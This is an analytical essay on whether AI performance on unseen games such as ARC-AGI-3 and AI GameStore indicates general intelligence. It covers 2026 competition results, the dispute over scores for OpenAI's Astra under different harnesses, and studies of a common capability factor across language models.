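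OpenAI has the stronger case in this dispute. Nobody asks human testers to forget their reasoning after every move, and the settings contain no information about games, unlike code that tells a model which object is probably the goal. But the line between general settings and game-specific help isn't sharp. Advice to "write the rules as a program and test it" would help a scientist in many fields, and it is also exactly the right advice for ARC-AGI-3.

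### The 2026 competition

The ARC Prize competition deliberately rewards specialised work. Entrants must publish their code and run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. They get four modest graphics cards for twelve hours for ARC-AGI-2, and one larger card for nine hours for ARC-AGI-3. These rules exclude the big commercial models.

ARC Prize announced the results on December 4. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Four teams passed the organisers' goal of 85 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, and Fields Model came second. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

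Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning, in which systems write explicit programs or rules, and test-time adaptation, in which they adjust to each task as they work on it. Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose paper won first prize, give a model the complete history of what it has seen and done in a game and let it search that history with code.

Tufa Labs' approach started with its June entry, called the Duck, which turns each game into a programming session. A small open model receives the state of the game as Python variables, writes code, takes an action, looks at the result, and carries on. It can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region. To avoid running out of memory, it keeps only its instructions and recent events. The Duck scored 1.21 on the hidden games, so the team's score rose about sixtyfold in less than six months.

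*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong late entry in more detail. The system uses the open language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Separate private rankings decide the prizes.

For a grid puzzle, several copies of the model work independently. Each writes programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids and tests them on the examples. The system then inspects the proposed solutions and revises the answers in a separate step. This inspection matters because a program can reproduce every example and still get the new grid wrong. If all the examples contain three red squares, "move the red squares" and "move the three squares" both fit them but give different results on a grid with four red squares.

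Each agent tests ideas about a game's rules by trying a few moves at a time. It keeps files listing the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and any code worth reusing. These files remain available when the model's context fills up. The system does not adjust the model's parameters on the test games, so anything it learns about a game has to be in its files or its current context.

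Much of the remaining work went into making the model fit the hardware. Frieder's system removes parts of the network, stores most of the rest with only three bits per number, and trains the reduced model to behave like the original. In each contest, one submission also used a version of the model trained further by trial and error. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

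It is hard to say how much of such a score comes from the general model and how much from the specialists' work in preparing it. Sarbloh used the same open model as Frieder's system and scored 16.53 on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, against 75.56. Nguyen and Trinh also used it, and their best ARC-AGI-2 score was 56.67, against 87.22. These gaps of 59 and 31 points between systems built on the same model suggest that design and training can affect scores substantially.

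However, some of this engineering only let a model use abilities it already had. Nguyen and Trinh raised another model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.81 to 44.03 percent within the twelve-hour limit, mostly by managing its time better. ARC Prize had measured 42.4 percent for the same model with no time limit and no special preparation, so nearly all of the gain was performance the model had lost on the contest's hardware.

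So the 2026 entries are weaker examples of narrow AI than they first appear. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Frieder's system is built around a language model that can write programs for many purposes, and people specialised it for two tests. The Tiny Recursive Model is a much clearer example of a system with no other abilities, and it scored 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

### Moving goalposts

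A defender of the inference from games to AGI can reply that each of these systems failed to meet a condition of the test. CadiaPlayer had a simulator. DQN and Agent57 practised on the games they were scored on. EMPA's designers knew what style of game it would face, and the ARC specialists had studied the format for months or trained on masses of similar puzzles. None of them could play whatever new game it was given, without preparation, about as well as a person. They are therefore not counterexamples to the claim that a system with that ability would have something close to general intelligence.

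The reply is valid, but it can be abused. If someone finds a flaw in the test after every success, no result could count against the claim, and nothing could count as passing. People who accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts are objecting to this.

Whether the accusation is fair depends largely on when somebody wrote the condition down. In 1992, long before DQN, Pell asked for games that nobody could prepare for. In 2019, two years before EMPA, Chollet explained why built-in knowledge and practice should both reduce the credit for a score. But Lehman and Miikkulainen did not withhold the simulator until 2015, eight years after CadiaPlayer's first title, so the defender's excuse in that case looks more like an afterthought.

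The record for the ARC tests is mixed. Their designers believed that unique puzzles and a private test set would prevent shortcuts, and concluded only after models began to do well that the private tasks must also differ in kind from the public ones. Chollet's 2019 formula already implied that success deserves little credit when it comes from training on similar tasks, but the practical rule came later. The sceptics have a better case about Chen's 91.25 percent. ARC Prize wrote a year before that result that the remaining gap in accuracy was "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", so it did not invent that view to explain the result away.

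ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target by definition, and says that new versions of the test are necessary as AI improves. Faisal reports that a fourth version, this time about inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. Chollet says we will know AGI has arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

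Looking for tasks that people can do and AI cannot is a sensible way to guide research, because a test that every system passes doesn't help researchers decide what to work on next. Using the absence of such tasks as the standard for AGI has two problems. Designers choose each new test because current AI does badly on it, so a low first score is partly a result of that selection and is weak evidence about AI's overall abilities. Also, nobody can establish that no such task exists. An AI might outperform people at nearly everything and still fail some odd puzzle that children find easy, just as people are fooled by simple optical illusions. The standard would be more useful as a matter of degree. Designers could report how many candidate tasks they tried before finding one that people could do and AI could not. A steep rise in that number would be informative even if designers could always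 find such a task eventually.

Some of the defender's conditions are also harder to check than others. An outsider who doesn't know a program's score can still find out whether it had a simulator or how many frames it played. "No shortcuts" is harder to check because people usually decide that a method was a shortcut after seeing how little else the system can do. If a shortcut is any method that works without general intelligence, the claim that only general intelligence can pass becomes true by definition and gives no information about games. "Not specially prepared" is easier to check than "no shortcuts" but harder than simulator access or frame counts, as the dispute over OpenAI's memory settings shows.

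The claim can still be tested if its defenders stick to checkable conditions. A system would refute it by matching people on a varied set of unseen games, under rules published beforehand, while being poor at most other intellectual work. None of the five kinds of specialised system fits that description. If such a system appeared and defenders replied that the games couldn't have been varied enough, critics would be right to call the claim unfalsifiable. Anyone who expects every pass to be the work of a specialised system should also say, before the next result comes in, which ordinary tasks they expect the winner to fail.

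## How recent AI models play games they have not seen

At the start of 2026, the general-purpose models that people use for writing and programming were bad at unfamiliar games. By November, one of them had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. These models can do much more than play games, so their results are more relevant to the inference to AGI than those of a specialised puzzle solver. Results changed so quickly in 2026 that a score from that year is hard to interpret without knowing the month.

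### AI GameStore in early 2026

Ying and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 100 games they had rebuilt from popular App Store and Steam titles. They also recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes per game, so about 11 people played each game. They set the median human score on each game at 100.

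The models could not keep up with a moving game, so the researchers wrote a harness that paused it after every second of play. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots, a list of its latest actions and its own notes. It replied with updated notes and five sets of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second. After 120 rounds, the model had played two minutes of game time.

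The pauses gave the models an advantage, because they could think for as long as they liked while people had to think as the game ran. But a model also had to choose a second of key presses in advance, which is a long time in a game like Flappy Bird. If choosing key presses in advance had been the main problem, the models should have done much better at puzzles and turn-based games than at the others. They did about equally well at both, which suggests that they mostly struggled to work out what to do.

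The best model reached 8.5 percent of the human median, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. Models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, and many spent at least 20 minutes on two minutes of play.

The 8.5 percent figure combines very different results. On 30 to 40 percent of the games, the models scored less than 1 percent of the median human score, so they made practically no progress. On most of the others they scored 10 to 30 percent of it, and they beat the median person at a handful of easy games that only required carrying out a simple strategy quickly.

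Ying and colleagues counted every score below 1 as 1, then combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Suppose a model makes no progress in four games out of ten and scores 30 in the other six. Its geometric mean is 7.7, although its ordinary average is about 18. If the lowest permitted score were 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would fall to 3.1 without any change in how the model played. This kind of average is useful because it stops a huge score in one easy game from hiding many failures. But the models failed completely at about a third of the games and played most of the others badly, so the 8.5 percent result does not mean that a model typically gets 8.5 percent of the way.

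The models did worst at games that needed memory, planning, or learning how the game's world works. They came close to the human median mainly in games that relied heavily on a single ability, and did much worse when games relied on more. These two patterns are hard to separate because a game that needs memory usually needs other abilities too. The finding about memory also depends on few games. Annotators rated each game's demands from 0 to 5, and the average rating for memory was 0.2, so at most 20 of the 100 games can have been rated above zero.

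The games were also less new to the models than "unseen" suggests. The researchers kept 90 of them private, but people who watched clips rated their mechanics as very similar to the original games' (85.6, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games). The models had probably read a good deal about the originals. This makes the models' failure more striking, though some of the human players may have known the originals too.

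### Reading rules and applying them

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already adapted the General Video Game AI framework for language models. Its arcade-style games are written in a description language, so new ones can be produced quickly when models have become familiar with the old. The models made basic errors about where things were and what to do next. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on GVGAI-LLM, also updated an older game benchmark for language models. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him on how they did: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

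A model can fail at a new game because it never finds out the rules, or because it knows them but can't work out what follows from them. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) uses games with formal rules to study the second kind of failure separately.

In October 2025, Lehrach and colleagues offered a way around that failure with code world models, in which the model writes a game's rules as code and ordinary search then chooses the moves. This usually worked well, even though half of the ten games hid information from the players, as card games do. The models of 2025 were evidently better at writing out a game's rules than at playing it.

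### The challenge of the top 100 games

In a 2026 paper, Togelius and colleagues argued that no established method was close to general video game playing. NYU summarises their objections to each. Programs that learn by trial and error become experts in the exact situations they have practised, and merely changing the colours on the screen can make them fail. Search needs a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models have learned mainly from text, not from sequences of game situations and moves, and their successes at well-known games often depend on software that people wrote for those games.

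Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper as predicting "almost certain failure" for a language model that faces an unseen game. It also reports a comparison between a learning program, which needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, and people, who usually master a new game in under ten hours. This comparison understates the gap, because the four million appears to come from Dubey and colleagues' experiment, in which people needed so few key presses that they would have finished in less than two minutes at the program's speed. But the gap is weak evidence about language models, because they start with far more knowledge than that program did.

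Togelius and colleagues proposed a harder test, in which an AI would have to win each of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store in roughly the time a person needs, with no earlier training on any of them. NYU estimates this time at perhaps tens of hours per game. The paper calls this "a very hard challenge that we are nowhere near solving".

The test has some clear advantages over AI GameStore. It uses the real games at full length, and many require a player to remember what happened hours earlier. But because it uses the most popular games, the ban on practice is almost impossible to enforce. These games have guides, reviews and hours of commentary online, and a model trained on the internet will have read them. A better version would use 100 new commercial games in the week of their release, before anyone had written about them.

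### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The prediction of almost certain failure was about right when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and the leading models scored under 1 percent, but by September it no longer held for these games.

| When | Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
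| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on September 3, the day OpenAI launched the model. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on November 18. Faisal notes that it needed the special set-up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two November scores on the standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

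The April change to the human baseline explains almost none of this rise, since it added only about half a percentage point to scores. The adapter does not explain it either, because scores with the standard harness alone rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, even though that median excludes testers who got stuck.

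Astra is unlikely to have seen the semi-private games, but the public ones had been available for more than five months when it came out. OpenAI therefore had time to train it on games made to resemble the public ones, though nobody outside the company can say whether it did.

### What the two set-ups do differently

Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, turns on the two settings that OpenAI recommended in July. These settings preserve the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condense long records.

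ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
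| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

On the standard harness, more thinking raised the score and lowered the cost. The run at medium effort scored 24 points lower than the run at maximum effort and cost nearly twice as much. Each action requires another call to the model, so a model that makes many unnecessary moves because it thinks too little ends up costing more.

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off. This suggests that much of the adapter's benefit comes from keeping a fuller record of the game, so that the model can look back at what each move did. Preserving private reasoning is less likely to be the main benefit, because there would have been little of it to preserve.

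Forgetting also made the model use more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and more time in games it won. Constantin reports that in the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort level under both set-ups, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Under the standard harness, the model presumably had to keep rediscovering what it had already known.

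The standard harness is the fairer way to compare Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra because it runs every company's model the same way, and Claude scores higher on it. The adapter is better for finding out whether an AI can play new games about as well as a person, because people are allowed to remember what they were thinking, and a low score on the standard harness may show only that a model takes poor notes.

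### How Astra keeps track of a game

ARC Prize noticed that Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the current state and planning moves. ARC Prize calls the result a compact symbolic world model.

*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one of ARC Prize's examples, Astra's notes on a game called s5i5. The notes begin "L8: hub q2" and then list lengths, including "14=1". ARC Prize explains that these entries record the level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of the game's mechanisms. Astra also noted which control carried out each operation.

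Notes like these save moves. For example, a game might have an arm that has to touch a target. Button A makes the arm one cell longer, and button B turns it a quarter turn to the right. The arm is two cells long and points up, and the target is five cells to the right of its base. A player who has written down both rules can see that pressing B once and A three times will reach the target in four moves, while a player who doesn't know what the buttons do has to use moves to find out.

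If a prediction is wrong, the player also knows which rule to correct. For example, if a player has written "A: length +1" and the arm grows by two cells the next time they press A, they know at once that the rule is incomplete. A player with only a vague impression of the game might not notice the difference.

A model's notes are not always a reliable guide to how it chooses its moves, since it might write one thing and act on another. With the standard harness, there is some reason to trust the notes because they are the model's only memory. With the adapter, much of the memory is hidden, so it is harder to tell how much the model relies on its notes.

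Earlier work had used this approach. EMPA kept explicit rules for each type of object, and Lehrach and colleagues had a model write the rules as code. The difference is that Astra apparently adopted the procedure by itself, and nobody seems to have designed it into the standard harness. Togelius and colleagues described programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, that AI models have effectively mastered. This may help explain why the procedure works so well, since a model that rewrites a strange game as symbols and rules has turned it into something much closer to programming.

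### The "AGI era" dispute

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era" at Astra's launch. Three days later, Constantin wrote that the company had declared this era based on the 99.9 percent score, and objected that the same model scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's own software.

Constantin is right that one common comparison is misleading. Many reports, including one by Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

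But the headline claim that the score came from "a harness, not the model" overstates the harness's effect. In July, OpenAI had found that the adapter's two main features tripled Sol's scores. If they had also tripled Sol's 7.8 percent, it would have reached about 23 percent, and the remaining gap of more than 75 points between Sol and Astra would be due to the models. The adapter contains no information about the games, so all understanding of them had to come from Astra. It is more accurate to say that the standard harness kept Astra from using what it had learned.

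A better objection to Brockman is that 55 turn-based puzzles are very different from the economically valuable work in OpenAI's own definition of AGI. He would have had a stronger case under Chollet's account of intelligence, since Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people did.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, replied to Brockman on the day of the launch. He called Astra's success on the test "great and impressive" but denied that it proved AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He suspected that Astra, like other recent models, would do best where answers can be checked. Games are like this, because the player eventually finds out whether a level is complete. Marcus called his whole reply very tentative, and complained that enthusiasts had got an early look at the model while sceptics had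 not.

Marcus also felt vindicated, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Astra's notes support the view that such models are useful. They give less support to the idea that engineers have to build the symbolic part by hand, because Astra seems to write its own. But Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works, so it might contain more hand-built machinery than outsiders can see. Marcus thought the most important unknown was how robust the ability would be outside the test.

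ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. On this reading, a score of 99.9 percent means that ARC-AGI-3 no longer detects a gap, though other tests still might.

This position is reasonable, and ARC Prize held it before Astra, having said when it launched the test that further versions would be necessary. But it implies that no single ARC test could have established AGI, which makes "ARC-AGI-3" a slightly unfortunate name for a benchmark whose results were bound to make headlines.

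### Commercial and real-time games

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence of how well it would play the top 100 games on Steam, because ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based and predictable and leave out much of what makes commercial games hard.

Some AI systems carry their abilities from one commercial game to another. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* against confusing this with reusing a learning method, which is a weaker achievement. DreamerV3, for example, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model and way of playing for each one. In a general game-playing agent, the same trained network must play different games.

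SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is of the stronger kind. It combines a game-playing agent with the reasoning abilities of the language model Gemini, and it can play three-dimensional games it was not specifically trained on. Luo and colleagues show it playing No Man's Sky, a space exploration game. But SIMA 2 mostly follows instructions that a user gives in words, such as to find an object or build something. A newcomer to a game has to work out what is worth doing, and an agent that follows instructions can leave much of this to the user.

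NitroGen, a model that Loïc Magne and colleagues released in January 2026, learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay videos covering more than 1,000 games. Luo and colleagues list The Witcher 3 and Rocket League among the games it plays. After further training on a game left out of its original training, it succeeded at up to 52 percent more tasks than a model trained on that game from scratch, which could mean a success rate of 61 percent instead of 40. The result shows only that experience with other games makes practice on a new one more effective.

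General-purpose language models have also finished some commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a long game that requires a lot of planning. But the game came out in 2004, and many walkthroughs for it are online. The same model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, so beating a familiar game is little evidence that a model can play unseen ones well.

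Moufarek and Bolton (2026) announced in August, in *From Atari to EVE Online*, that DeepMind was now prototyping new gameplay with game studios. EVE Online would be a demanding test for an agent because thousands of people share its universe, it has no ending, and players have to decide for themselves whether to trade, fight or build alliances. But the announcement is about research and new kinds of play, and is not evidence that an agent can play EVE Online competently.

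Speed is another obstacle. The models in AI GameStore often needed at least 20 minutes for two minutes of play. At that rate, a 20-hour commercial game would take more than eight days, even if it could be paused every second. Online games can't be paused. Faster models would help, and so would a system in which a slow model plans while a fast one handles the controls.

Playing a game for tens of hours may now be less difficult for AI models. According to NYU's summary, Togelius and colleagues thought that language models could not build up and refine knowledge over a long interaction, and that overcoming this would probably take entirely new architectures. Astra does build up knowledge over the six or more levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game, using notes and a condensed record. It is unclear whether this would still work after 20 hours, because each round of condensing can discard a detail that matters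 later.

The paradox Togelius described in the interview with NYU Tandon has also weakened. He said models could write a playable game from a single prompt but couldn't play one. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 built the first version of a first-person shooter in about eight hours, from one prompt and without human feedback. The same model scored 79 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so it can also play at least some unfamiliar games.

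AI GameStore would be a good test of how far the improvement extends. Ying and colleagues' published results cover only models from 2025, which failed at memory, planning and learning a game's rules, all abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires. If those failures were the main obstacle, models like Astra and Fable 5.2 should now do far better on the 90 private games, even with the old pausing harness. If they still made no progress on a third of the games, that would suggest that skill at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't carry over even to other short games.

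## Whether skill at new games predicts other abilities

A person who learns an unfamiliar puzzle game within an hour is probably also better than average at arithmetic, vocabulary and remembering a list of names. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He attributed this to a common factor, which psychologists call g, for general intelligence. If AI models have a similar common factor, a good result on unseen games is evidence about abilities that the games don't test. Otherwise, those abilities have to be tested separately.

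### The common factor in people

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose skill at new games and vocabulary correlate at 0.5. Someone who beats 98 percent of people at games can expect to beat about 84 percent of them at vocabulary. That is a useful guess, but about one in eight of these players will have a below-average vocabulary.

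To look for a common factor, called g, researchers give many people a range of tests and find the weighted total of their scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much scores differ. This total is the first principal component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says it usually captures 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people. If ten tests all correlated with one another at 0.4, it would capture 46 percent. Common factors from independently built test batteries have correlated with one another above 0.95, and a person's g also predicts school results and job performance.

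Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. People may differ in some basic capacity that every test uses, such as how fast the brain processes information. Or each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use. Abilities may also help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more facts and then finds reading easier.

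Employers can ignore this dispute, because the correlation holds whatever causes it. The cause matters when testing a machine, because all these explanations rely on facts about human brains and childhoods. Unlike any human, Agent57 trained for the equivalent of roughly 42 years on Atari games without learning language.

### The common factor across AI models

Researchers have found something like g in language models by treating each model like a person taking a battery of tests. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. They represented comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, and together they explained 82 percent of the variance. The researchers advised some caution because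 the sample was small and the statistical fit was somewhat poor.

Most later studies give a single factor a larger role. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that explained about 66 percent of the variance among 591 models. According to Krakauer, they interpreted it as achievement, which resembles stored knowledge, and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Unseen games are supposed to test fluid intelligence, so even a strong factor of this kind might be only weakly related to performance on them.

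Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in a sample of 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half, based on the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. Krakauer's main figure is the highest, at 90 percent.

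| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% by one |
| Epoch AI | not stated | drawn from 39 | about half by one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one |

These percentages are hard to compare, partly because using fewer tests makes a common factor look stronger. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the first component accounts for 46 percent of the variance with ten tests and 55 percent with four. Krakauer's 90 percent comes from only five benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. Epoch AI filled gaps in its data with estimates based on similar models, which may also make the scores look more uniform than they are.

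The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), supports a mixed answer. It used more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard to compare six ways in which their benchmark scores might be related. Hardy and colleagues favoured a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. However, many of the entries were modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent models.

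Part of the common factor arises because newer models are better than older ones. Suppose a group of models from 2020 averages 20 points at both chemistry and games, and an equally large group from 2026 averages 80 at both. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Across the combined groups, chemistry and games scores correlate at 0.9, even though knowing which 2026 model is best at chemistry doesn't help predict which is best at games.

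Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects how many parameters a model has. The factor disappeared when Kearns fitted a statistical model that treated size as a separate influence. It still captures a real pattern, since larger models do tend to be better at most things. But a small model can also score high, as the seven-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model did on ARC-AGI-1, without the other abilities that usually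 accompany a high score.

The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer grouped the models by release date and analyzed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. The drop could reflect developers improving some abilities more than others. However, the later group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have explained at least a third of the variance whatever their scores were.

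The evidence also includes existing games. Balrog, a benchmark in Epoch AI's data, tests models on games such as NetHack. Its weight in the main component is 0.27, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so the models that played Balrog's games well mostly did well on science questions too. A benchmark based on Factorio, a game about building factories, fits this pattern less well. It is not among the dozen benchmarks with the largest weights in the main component, but it has a weight of 0.33 in a much smaller second component. That component combines skill at long computer tasks with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics, and it is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it.

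Balrog's result is decent evidence that skill at games correlated with other abilities in ordinary language models. It is weaker evidence about new games, because the models could have read about the games in Balrog.

### Why training for a test can break the correlation

Suppose that among 100 models, each extra 10 points on a games test goes with 7 extra points on a programming test. A company then trains one of them on thousands of lookalike games, and its games score rises by 40 points. Its programming score might not rise at all, although the earlier pattern would imply a gain of 28 points. That pattern came from differences in size, data and age that affected both scores, whereas the new training may affect only the games score.

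The same can happen with people. Vocabulary is a good indicator of general intelligence, but someone who memorises the test's word list will score well without becoming any better at arithmetic. Psychologists can mostly prevent this by keeping their tests secret, but AI companies know in advance roughly what the popular benchmarks look like and have a commercial reason to do well on them.

Training can improve one ability while weakening another. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

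How often the correlation fails depends on why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but training a model to play new games would also make it better at law and chemistry in the deep world, and only better at games in the contingent one.

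Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance on other tasks. The truth is probably somewhere in between and may differ from one pair of abilities to another. For example, learning to test hypotheses in games very likely helps a model at least a little with debugging software, but is very unlikely to teach it any contract law.

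Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on correlate with general capability. ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate in March 2026, but the leading models all scored under 1 percent, so their scores differed too little to show a correlation. By the autumn, scores varied enough for a comparison, but companies had had months to train on the public games.

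### Strong at code and weak at games, and the reverse

The clearest evidence that models can be good at other tasks but bad at new games is from the first months of 2026. The reasoning models of that period solved olympiad-level mathematics problems and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, made programming agents commercially successful. Yet they made almost no progress in ARC-AGI-3's games and did badly in AI GameStore.

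Language models have done poorly even at a game played entirely in text. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models on Zork, a 1977 adventure game in which the player reads descriptions of places and types commands. The models averaged less than 10 percent of the 350 available points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got about 75. Giving them detailed instructions based on the game's manual made no difference. ChatGPT repeatedly went back to a mailbox it had already emptied.

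Gerrits thinks a human player of any skill level would avoid such repetition. This is plausible, but the study had no human players. Attempts were limited to 500 moves and ended early if the character died or the model gave up. A human newcomer would probably also finish far short of 350 points under those rules. The repeated visits to the mailbox are therefore better evidence of a weakness than the low scores are.

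*ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation for the gap between programming and games. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and if it gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. A game designed to resemble nothing else gives feedback, but a model has little knowledge to apply to it. The paper says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of a field.

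That contrast is too strong, since people who know nothing about medicine also reason badly about symptoms. The explanation also doesn't fit Zork very well. Descriptions of the game and solutions to its puzzles have been available for decades, and in one attempt Claude remarked that the maze has a specific solution. The models also had the full record of their current attempt. They seem to have had trouble using information they already had.

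The pattern partly reversed in the autumn. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The results also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

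The two results compare the agents with different people, so they do not show that the agents were at human level in games and below it in research. ARC-AGI-3's baseline comes from members of the public. OpenAI's researchers can do its tasks in an afternoon, but most of the people who tested the games could not do them at all. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and the agents may not have used the same model that ARC Prize tested.

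The figures show that a nearly perfect games score does little to predict which parts of a job an AI can do. Someone who knew only the 99.9 percent score would have had no reason to expect the AI to succeed at checking training runs but fail at inference code.

By OpenAI's figure, its agents could do 23 percent of the research tasks in March, when leading models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. That much research evidently didn't require skill at new games. Over the next seven months, research success doubled while scores on the games went from almost zero to almost perfect. These gains are consistent with a common cause, but two abilities can both improve during a period of rapid progress without being otherwise related.

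### Whether a games test measures general intelligence

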